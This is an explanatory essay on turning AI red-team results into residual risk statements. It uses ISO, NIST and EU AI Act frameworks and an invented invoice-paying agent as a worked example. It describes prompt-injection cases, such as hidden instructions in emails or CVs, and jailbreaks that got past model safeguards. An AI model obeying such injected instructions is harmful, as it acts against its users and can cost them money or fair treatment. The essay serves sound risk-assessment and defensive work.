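# Turning AI red-team findings into residual risk statements

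## What red teams report and what a risk decision needs

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system at its owner's request to find out how it fails. A red team, which may consist of people, programs or both, usually describes the attacks that worked and reports an attack success rate, the share of its attacks that succeeded. A residual risk statement sets out what harm the system could still cause with its safeguards running, how likely that harm is, and who has accepted that risk. An organisation needs this statement to decide whether to run the system, but writing it from a success rate requires information that the red team usually does not have.

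*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because red teams originally challenged the assumptions behind a plan, while most AI red teams look for flaws in an existing model. They also warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone ranks the findings by risk, fixes them and checks the fixes.

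In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which was formed in 2018. They advise starting from a harm that could happen in the real world and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. For each operation, the team records the system, the actor it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. In one example, a scammer emails hidden instructions to a user whose AI assistant summarises their email. The assistant follows the instructions and puts a malicious link in the summary. The impact depends on what the link does if the user clicks it, which might be to steal data or install malware. The red team only identifies such problems, and product teams are responsible for fixing them.

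### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The attacker and the user are the same person. In a prompt injection the user is normally the victim: the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. (An agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, such as an email account or a payment service.)

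In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate only needs a way to get a document to the model, not an account on the recruiter's system or technical access to it. A count of possible attackers for prompt injection should therefore include everyone who can send the system an email or publish a page it might read, whereas a count for jailbreaks includes only the people who can use the system.

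Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it is asked to work on as one stream of text. David C points out that the model has no built-in distinction between the two and only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

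### One attack, several success rates

The same prediction process explains why an input can fail once and succeed the next time. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Different draws early on can lead the same agent to flag a suspicious email on one run and obey it on another.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in a simulated workplace. It gave the agent ordinary tasks and planted malicious ones in the material the agent had to read. Across five malicious tasks, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on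 average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The model is old now, but repeated attempts still matter for its successors.

Both numbers are attack success rates for the same agent and the same five tasks, so the term needs a qualifier whenever it appears. The per-attempt rate is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The within-k rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same goal succeeds. The two can differ widely, and both also depend on the environment and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's published account of its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, one attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Safeguards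 lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

The measured rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats the rate as the joint product of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For this reason, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published claims that one system is safer than another rely on rates that aren't comparable.

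### Why a retest does not close the finding

In ordinary penetration testing, hired testers try to break into a computer system. When they find a flaw, the developers repair it and the testers repeat the attack. If the attack now fails, the testers close the finding. Some flaws in AI products can be handled the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service with an outdated component, through which an attacker's crafted file could reach the service's internal resources. The developers addressed this known cause by updating the component and moving it into an isolated environment.

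SQL injection is an example of a flaw that can be repaired completely. The attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and a badly written application executes it. Parameterised queries, which pass data to the database separately from the command, prevent this whatever the attacker types. David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix. OpenAI has conceded much the same, saying of the agent in its Atlas browser that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

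Developers can still lower the rate of successful attacks. OpenAI released a retrained model and stronger safeguards for Atlas after its own automated red team found a new class of attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 listed no successful injections across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The zero in the browser scenarios needs careful interpretation, since attacks on the same model occasionally succeeded in the broader test.

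A clean test result is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. If a system fails once in 100 prompts, then by Kaur's arithmetic, 299 independent prompts will all come back clean less than 5% of the time, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the system fails once in 1,000 prompts, the same 299 will all come back clean about three times in four, so the tester learns little. Neither calculation covers attacks that the tester did not think of but others might. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that more than 400 participants in a public contest made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models. The models differed sharply in how many attacks got through, so a buyer choosing between two agents would still want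 to know which one breaks less often.

A fairly dependable way to reduce a particular failure to zero is to take the decision away from the model. An agent with no access to a payment service cannot pay a fraudster, however persuasive the email. David C recommends limits like this, enforced by conventional software, over trying to filter out malicious text. But they make the agent less useful, and a firm that wants an agent to pay invoices has to give it some way to pay them.

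### What the person accepting the risk has to know

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and other treatment. Risk acceptance is the informed decision to carry that risk rather than reduce it further, pass it to an insurer or give up the activity. The risk owner has the authority and accountability to make that decision, and should judge the risk against criteria that the organisation set beforehand. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) formally defines these terms. Acceptance means very little unless the risk owner is able to refuse the risk. David C tells risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk which no product can fully remove, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

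A risk owner wants to know roughly how much harm to expect, how bad it could get and how certain those estimates are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in April 2025 (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), acknowledged that red teaming did not yet supply this. The paper was discussing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a model lacks a dangerous capability, its developer can argue from that. If the model has the capability, the developer must argue that the safeguards will hold, using evidence from red teaming. The paper said red teaming could measure how hard the capability was to reach, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". This discussion concerned misuse severe enough to harm humanity, but a firm assessing its own financial risk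 faces the same difficulty.

Risk depends partly on how often a system is attacked. A red team attacks because its client asked it to, so its results don't show how many criminals will attack next year. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts may never cause a loss if it faces five attempts a year, but will probably cause many if it faces a million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore treats the number of attacks as something to estimate separately. One estimator in the study gave a best guess of about 200 attacks a year and a lower bound of about 75, and attributed the uncertainty to a lack of useful historical information.

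The attackers' knowledge matters at least as much. In CAISI's tests of the 2024 model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated tasks to develop attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. A team that used only existing attacks would have reported about one-seventh of that rate. Shah and colleagues expect that a malicious actor may put in far more effort than a red team, so they suggest compensating by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards during the test. But the resulting rate may well be higher than ordinary criminals would achieve, so the reader of the report has to know which kind of test produced it.

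Risk also depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who can send 200 emails for almost nothing is more likely to succeed than one whose account the operator closes after the third failure. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an operator who watches for failed tool calls may catch them early. A red team's success rate normally doesn't reflect whether anyone would have noticed the attempts.

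Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they would do. CAISI's 57% is an average that gives equal weight to five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and emailing a ransom demand. CAISI's staff found that data theft succeeded less often than some of the other tasks but would do much more damage, while running a malicious program was both easy to achieve and serious. Counting successes can also mislead because many of them may be the same attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*.

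The same doubts apply when a red team finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that failing to identify risks does not mean the risk is low, because results depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they had, how many rounds of attack they ran and which tools the model could use.

### The payment agent

In an invented example, a firm runs an AI agent that reads email from suppliers and can pay invoices of up to $50,000 without a person's approval. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone sends an email with hidden instructions that make the agent pay money it should not. The firm hires a red team, which tries 40 attack scenarios 50 times each. Ten of the 2,000 attempts succeed, seven in one scenario (A), three in another (B), and none in the other 38.

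The firm itself expects 10 campaigns a year, each consisting of 20 messages. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes at one goal. The firm estimates an average loss of $40,000 per success.

| Fact | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Largest invoice the agent can pay unattended | $50,000 | The firm's settings |
| Scenarios tested | 40 | Red team |
| Attempts per scenario | 50 | Red team |
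| Attempts in all | 2,000 | Red team |
| Successes | 10 (seven in A, three in B) | Red team |
| Campaigns expected per year | 10 | The firm's estimate |
| Messages per campaign | 20 | The firm's estimate |
| Average loss per success | $40,000 | The firm's estimate |

The last three rows matter as much to the firm's decision as the ten successes, and more red teaming of the same kind would not make them more certain. Evidence for them would have to come from elsewhere, such as the firm's fraud records or its bank.

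## Setting the acceptance criteria first: the ISO approach

None of the figures in the payment agent's table measures how much loss the firm is prepared to bear. Under ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the best-known international standard on risk, an organisation decides this before it assesses anything. The standard, usually called ISO 31000, is a short set of guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. Auditors can use it as a benchmark, but they cannot certify an organisation against it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and it remains current. An ISO committee has since drafted a third edition, and the comment period on that draft closed by March 2026, according to ISO.

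ISO defines its terms in ISO 31073, a companion vocabulary titled *Risk Management* (2022). Risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The payment agent's objective is to pay genuine invoices on time, and the firm is uncertain how often someone will trick the agent into paying a false one. Treatment is anything an organisation does to modify a risk. Residual risk is the risk left after treatment. It "can contain unidentified risk", so a list of the attacks that got past the safeguards describes only part of it. After accepting a risk, the organisation has to keep monitoring it.

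### Context and criteria

The process begins by defining the scope and context. For the payment agent, the scope might be the agent, its mailbox and its access to the payment service over one year of operation. The context includes the firm's contracts with suppliers, the laws that apply to it and its chances of recovering a fraudulent payment from the bank.

The organisation then sets its risk criteria. ISO asks it to decide how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, over what period, how it will combine several risks, and how much loss it can absorb. ISO prescribes this process but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. Two firms could therefore follow the standard faithfully, read the same red-team report and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

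In the invented example, the firm adopts two criteria before the red team starts work:

- The expected loss from prompt injection must be below $50,000 a year.
- The chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year must be at most 10%.

Expected loss is the average of the year's possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is, so it can be low even when a very bad year is possible. Suppose an agent had a 20% chance of losing $200,000 in a year and otherwise lost nothing. Its expected loss would be $40,000, which is under the firm's limit, but its chance of a very bad year would be twice what the firm allows. An agent that lost exactly $60,000 every year would never lose $100,000 in a year, but its expected loss would be over the limit.

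A 1% chance of losing $4 million would also meet both criteria, since the expected loss is again $40,000. A firm that could not survive such a loss would need a further limit. The payment agent is fairly unlikely to lose that much, because it would take 80 payments at the $50,000 maximum, and someone should notice well before the 80th.

The criteria apply to the agent as a whole. If the firm applied the $50,000 limit to each of the 40 attack scenarios separately, it could accept 40 risks of $49,000 each and expect to lose nearly $2 million a year.

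Setting the limits early matters because people who have seen a result may choose a limit that the system meets, especially if a launch date is close. ISO says the criteria should be in place at the start of the assessment, but it also calls them "dynamic" and expects organisations to amend them when necessary. A change in a firm's finances, for example, may be a good reason to amend them. The firm should record who changed the limit, when and why, so that later readers can judge whether the change was justified or made to fit the result.

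### Where the red team's results enter

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding and describing the risks, and a red team contributes to this by showing that something can happen. Before the test, the firm may not have known that an email like the one in scenario A could trigger a payment, and a single success would have been enough to show this. ISO also asks the organisation to consider the limits of its knowledge and the assumptions of the people involved. For a red team, those limits include the attacks it had no time to try.

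In the analysis step, the firm works out how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be. ISO lists the effectiveness of existing controls among the factors to consider, and a success rate is mainly evidence about that factor. It measures how often the safeguards failed against these particular attacks. The firm still has to estimate how many attacks to expect and how much harm each success would cause. ISO also says decision makers should be told about the assumptions, exclusions and limitations behind an analysis. An analyst who is told only that 10 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, and not what the attackers knew or how the judge scored the attempts, cannot pass that information on.

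Evaluation compares the results of the analysis with the criteria. The red team's success rate of 0.5% can't be compared directly with a limit of $50,000 a year, so the firm first needs an estimate in dollars a year. ISO then lists five possible decisions: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, maintain the existing controls or reconsider the objectives. Further analysis makes sense when the true figure could plausibly lie on either side of the limit. Reconsidering the objectives might mean asking whether the firm needs an agent to pay invoices unattended.

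### The likelihood-by-consequence matrix

Many organisations do their analysis and evaluation with a matrix. ISO's vocabulary expresses the level of a risk as a combination of its consequences and their likelihood. A matrix puts one of these on each axis, divides both into bands and gives every cell a rating. ISO 31000 does not require one. This invented matrix has three bands on each axis:

| Likelihood | Minor loss (under $10,000) | Moderate loss ($10,000 to $100,000) | Major loss (over $100,000) |
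|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (more than once in 2 years) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (once in 20 years to once in 2 years) | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than once in 20 years) | Low | Low | Medium |

ISO distinguishes a probability, which is a number from 0 to 1, from a frequency, which is a number of events per unit of time. A red-team success rate of 0.5% is a probability per attempt, whereas the rows of the matrix are frequencies, so filing the risk under "rare" because the rate is low is a common error. If real attacks succeeded as often as the red team's, a firm that received two hostile messages a year would suffer a successful attack about once a century, while the firm in the example, which expects 200, would suffer about one a year. With an average loss of $40,000, the payment agent belongs in a cell rated High, and the error moves it to one rated Low.

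Matrices have faults even when everyone uses the right units. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. The matrix above does this. A loss of $90,000 that happens 0.4 times a year on average has an expected cost of $36,000 a year, and the matrix rates it Medium. A loss of $15,000 that happens 0.6 times a year has an expected cost of $9,000, and the matrix rates it High.

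Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Attacks on AI agents may sometimes follow this pattern, since the data thefts in CAISI's tests were less frequent but more damaging.

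People usually defend matrices as good enough for triage. The 2009 edition of IEC 31010, a companion standard on assessment techniques, described the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which of many risks need closer analysis. A firm with 200 findings cannot build a loss model for each, and a rough sort takes little effort. This seems reasonable as long as the closer analysis follows.

Even a rough sort can miss an important risk, though. A loss of $50 million once every 25 years averages $2 million a year, yet the matrix above rates it only Medium because its top loss band has no upper limit. It would be safer to send every finding with a major consequence for closer analysis, however unlikely it looks.

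A matrix is much less suitable for the final decision. The cell for likely, moderate losses contains the $9,000-a-year risk, which is well within the firm's limit for expected loss, and a $90,000 loss that happens twice a year, which far exceeds it. Both get the same rating, so the firm cannot tell from the matrix whether it has met its criteria.

### Treatment, monitoring and recording

If a risk fails the criteria, the organisation treats it. ISO gives seven options, most of which fit under four headings: avoid, reduce, share and retain. (The exception is to take on more risk in pursuit of an opportunity.) For the payment agent, they might look like this:

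| Option | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Let the agent prepare payments but never make them |
| Reduce the likelihood | Allow payments only to bank accounts that staff have already verified |
| Reduce the consequences | Lower the $50,000 limit on unattended payments |
| Share | Buy insurance against fraudulent payments |
| Retain | Accept the remaining risk by an informed decision |

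ISO also lists removing the source of a risk as a way to reduce it. The firm cannot remove the people who send hostile emails, but it could stop the agent from reading email and have suppliers submit invoices through a form with fixed fields. This would leave fewer places to hide instructions, though any free text the agent still read could contain them.

A firm can combine these options, and if it reduces a risk, it normally retains what is left. ISO notes that the extent of risk sharing can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is. For example, an insurance policy that is vague about payments made by software may leave most of the loss with the firm.

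Treatment can also fail or create new risks. If the firm asks an employee to approve every payment above $5,000, a busy employee may start approving them without looking. ISO therefore describes treatment as a loop in which the organisation chooses an option, carries it out, assesses whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tries something else if it isn't. The red team can help assess the treatment by running another round of attacks.

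ISO 31000 is less helpful when no treatment works well enough. It tells the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. Avoiding the risk is also a treatment, and it is nearly always possible, so a strict reader would conclude that the firm should withdraw the agent's access to payments. But a manager who wanted to keep the agent running could cite the advice to record and review, and say the firm was following the standard.

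Monitoring, review and recording run alongside all the other steps. To monitor and review the risk, the firm might count the suspicious emails that arrive and compare the total with the 200 it expected, or repeat the assessment when the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version. ISO says that decision makers should know the nature and extent of the remaining risk, and that the organisation should document it. This record supplies the material for the statement that the risk owner eventually signs.

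### Standards for information security and for AI

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022) adapts the general process to information security. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops many technology standards jointly with ISO. The 2022 edition is current, though ISO/IEC registered preliminary work on a revision in July 2026.

That edition's additions include the risk scenario, a chain of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. In the payment agent's case, an attacker posing as a supplier sends an email with hidden instructions, the agent reads and follows them, the payment service accepts the order, and the money leaves before anyone can stop it. Writing out the chain helps the firm see which links the red team tested. If the test ended when the agent issued the order, it provides no evidence about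 whether the bank would have blocked the payment.

The standard also contrasts two ways of identifying risks. An asset-based approach starts from what needs protection and looks for weaknesses in it. An event-based approach starts from what could happen and who might cause it, much as Microsoft's red team works backwards from a harm. The event-based approach seems a better starting point for an AI agent, because the damage often comes from the agent misusing access it is supposed to have. An inventory of assets could record the mailbox and the payment service as secure without anyone considering what happens when one agent connects them.

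ISO/IEC 27005 is also more explicit about who accepts the risk. It has the organisation identify risk owners at the same stage as the risks, and it later covers their approval of the treatment plan and the acceptance of the residual risk. A firm that follows this order knows who will decide whether to accept the residual risk before it knows what that risk is.

Two further standards deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), offers guidance on AI risk to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, so it covers both the developer of a model and the firm that uses the model to pay invoices. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against this standard. A certificate is evidence that the organisation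 has a process for assessing and treating AI risks, but it does not show that a particular agent resists prompt injection.

ISO has not yet published a standard on AI red teaming, so a client that asks for a red-team report "to ISO standard" has no published ISO format to point to. In April 2025 ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, whose planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting red-team findings. ISO still listed it at the same early stage in June 2026. A more general specification in the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains how to use the risks of an AI system to choose suitable tests, which is a different task from turning test results into a statement of risk.

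### NIST, the EU and whose risk counts

The US standards agency NIST also lets organisations decide how much risk is acceptable. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks them to determine and document their own risk tolerance, which is their readiness to bear risk in order to achieve their objectives. NIST is firmer than ISO about unacceptable risks, and says that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. It also notes that residual risk directly affects the people who use a system, and asks organisations to document that risk for buyers and end users.

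The EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be acceptable. A separate code of practice addresses developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, with measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. But the Act does not give an acceptable level of risk either.

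CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the Act, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it too specifies no level. It covers harm to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights, and expressly excludes the management of risks faced by organisations. Under ISO 31000, by contrast, an organisation considers the effect of uncertainty on its own objectives, although ISO tells it to take account of its obligations and the views of others. The European draft also ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, whereas ISO refers to the organisation's values, objectives and resources.

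This difference could change the outcome of an assessment. Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs, and some candidates use prompt injection to raise their scores. The company might lose almost nothing, while honest candidates lose interviews they should have had. An assessment that considered only the company's financial losses could find the risk negligible, but it would not answer the question in Article 9.

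As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, partly because the supporting standards were late. The proposal set final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Providers should therefore take their deadline from the amended Act, not the 2024 text. The draft standard went out for comment only in May 2026, with publication planned for March 2027.

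The payment agent probably falls outside Article 9, because paying a company's invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses. The firm chose its two limits itself, and its managers would have to defend them to its owners, bank and auditors.

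## Describing a finding: harm, attacker and severity

The payment agent's two limits are amounts of money lost in a year, so the firm needs findings that it can connect to a loss. A red team that reports only "the model was jailbroken" leaves out who would attack, how they would reach the agent, what they could take and what it would cost the firm. For the payment agent, "jailbroken" is also the wrong word, because the person sending the hostile email isn't the agent's user. A better report describes a short risk scenario of the kind ISO/IEC 27005 recommends. For scenario A, it might look like this:

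| Part | Scenario A |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal posing as a supplier, with no account on the firm's systems |
| Route | An email with hidden instructions, which the agent reads while processing invoices |
| Affected asset | The firm's money, which the agent can reach through the payment service |
| Loss | Up to $50,000 per payment, less anything the bank recovers |

Different people can check different rows. The staff who run the mail system know whether such an email would reach the agent, and the finance department knows how often the bank recovers a fraudulent payment. Filling in the rows also shows which findings don't matter much. If an employee tricks the agent into writing a rude poem, there is an attacker and a route but hardly any loss. If the same hidden instructions could also make the agent email the firm's supplier list to a stranger, that deserves its own scenario, since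 the asset and the loss are different.

### The probabilistic threat model

A scenario describes how a loss could happen. To say how likely it is, the red team also has to decide what counts as a success and which attacks it is estimating the success of. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a probabilistic threat model, which they write as M = (s, D, C):

- **s** is the success criterion, a rule that gives 1 to a response that counts as a successful attack and 0 to any other response.
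- **D** is the goal distribution, which describes the goals attackers pursue and how likely each one is.
- **C** is the conditions, which include the attackers' resources, their information and the constraints they work under.

These define what a success rate is supposed to estimate, which is the probability that an attack meets criterion s when its goal comes from D and the attacker works under C. The red team must also say whether the rate is per attempt or within k attempts. The definition was written for jailbreaks, where the goal is a forbidden request. For the payment agent, the goal is a payment the attacker wants, and the "response" has to include what the agent does as well as what it writes.

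The firm might define success as a completed payment of money it does not owe. Under this rule, persuading the agent to pay a genuine invoice two weeks early would not count, though a firm short of cash might want it to. A criterion can also be precise but useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of classing a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

They also separate the criterion from the judge that applies it. The criterion defines the true answer, and the judge is a practical substitute that makes mistakes. For the payment agent, a program that compares the payment log with a list of genuine debts should make very few mistakes. Determining whether a chatbot's chemistry advice is dangerous is much harder for a program.

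The goal distribution is harder to fill in, because the firm does not know what real attackers will try. The red team's overall success rate of 0.5% weights its 40 scenarios equally, but 14% of attempts at scenario A succeeded, compared with about 0.15% of attempts at the other 39 combined. If half of all real attacks resembled scenario A and the rest were spread evenly over the others, the success rate per attempt would be about 7%, or 14 times the red team's rate, for the same agent.

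For the conditions, the firm might assume that an attacker sends 20 messages from an ordinary email account, cannot see the agent's instructions and learns that an attack has worked only when money arrives. It should also record the model version and the safeguards in place. It is easy to forget to specify where the attacker practises. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target system, from transfer attacks, developed on a different one. Practising on the firm's own agent would leave a trail of suspicious emails, but a criminal might be able to rent the same underlying model and practise on that unnoticed.

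### Forbidden outputs and harmful outcomes

A forbidden output, which is something the system should not have produced, may not lead to a harmful outcome, which is damage to someone. For example, an attack might make the payment agent write that a false invoice is genuine, but the agent might never try to pay it. The agent might also make a tool call, meaning that it orders the payment service to pay, and have the order rejected because the amount is above $50,000. If the payment goes through, the attack has caused a harmful outcome.

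Suppose the red team ran its attacks against a test copy of the payment service and counted only completed payments as successes. Its logs could also show how often the agent got as far as the earlier stages:

| What the red team counts | Attempts out of 2,000 | Per-attempt rate | Expected number in 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent describes a false invoice as genuine | 60 | 3% | 6 |
| The agent orders the payment | 16 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
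| The payment service completes the payment | 10 | 0.5% | 1 |

The firm's estimate of $40,000 per success applies to the last row. Multiplying it by the 3% rate would overstate the expected loss sixfold. The other two rows are still worth reporting because they show how much the firm depends on the payment service to catch the agent's mistakes. If the firm switched to a less strict service, some of the six rejected orders could become losses.

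Any harm from a chatbot's output usually happens outside the conversation, so a red team can observe only the output. As a result, test sets can include "harmful" requests whose answers would harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

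Confusing outputs with outcomes can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone.

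Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had obtained an output the safeguards were meant to block, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing from it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but checking what an attacker could already do with other tools was the right test. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

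### Existence proofs and measurements

Some findings show only that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and they exempt it from their criticism of success rates because it doesn't try to measure anything. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on nearly all forbidden requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of red teaming in April 2026. In July, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a similar result for the model's successor, GPT-5.6. Neither finding needs a success rate to be important, because if a developer has argued that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for its model, one example is enough to refute the argument.

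A measurement estimates how often something happens, and the estimate depends on the whole threat model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In their simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Other techniques or tasks might have produced different figures, although it is hard to imagine a reasonable choice that would make the safeguards look strong.

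Scenarios A and B are both kinds of finding at once. They prove that an email can make the agent pay a fraudster, and the counts of seven and three out of 50 roughly measure how often it does. Many findings have no usable count. If a red team tries ideas until one works and reports only that one, its report contains one attack and one success, but the success rate is not 100%.

A single break can settle the decision if it is severe and repeatable. Suppose the red team had found an email that made the agent pay out $50,000 on each of 20 tries. The firm wants at most a 10% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year, and three such emails would take it past that amount. It would be unwise to keep the agent running while the firm tried to estimate how likely a criminal is to discover the same wording. A break that the team saw once and could not reproduce is weaker evidence, since it might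 have been an error in the test. A repeatable break that does little harm, such as making the agent write rude poems, does not settle the decision.

### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

The Fable 5 episode also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

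The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up such an expert, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
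- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already has the recipe.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work can score 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. People can raise this level but cannot lower it. They may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. They may also raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other known problems.

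Here are two invented findings. In the first, a specialist spends months learning how to get a model to analyse one software flaw, and reports the method privately. In the second, someone posts a prompt on a public forum that stops the model from refusing requests for help with most kinds of cyberattack.

| Axis | Narrow and laborious | Broad and public |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Moderate: saves an expert some time | Very high: gives expert-level help |
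| Breadth | Zero: works on one vulnerability | Very high: works on most offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: needs skilled prompting and many retries | Very high: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Zero: took months and remains confidential | Very high: anyone can copy it |
| Likely level | CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The second grade is fairly certain, because one of Anthropic's examples is very similar. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that example as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and Anthropic rates it CJS-4. The grader would have good reason to raise the first grade if the flaw turned out to be critical, unknown to defenders and present in software that millions of people use.

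Grades can also change because of developments outside the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find it that month, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

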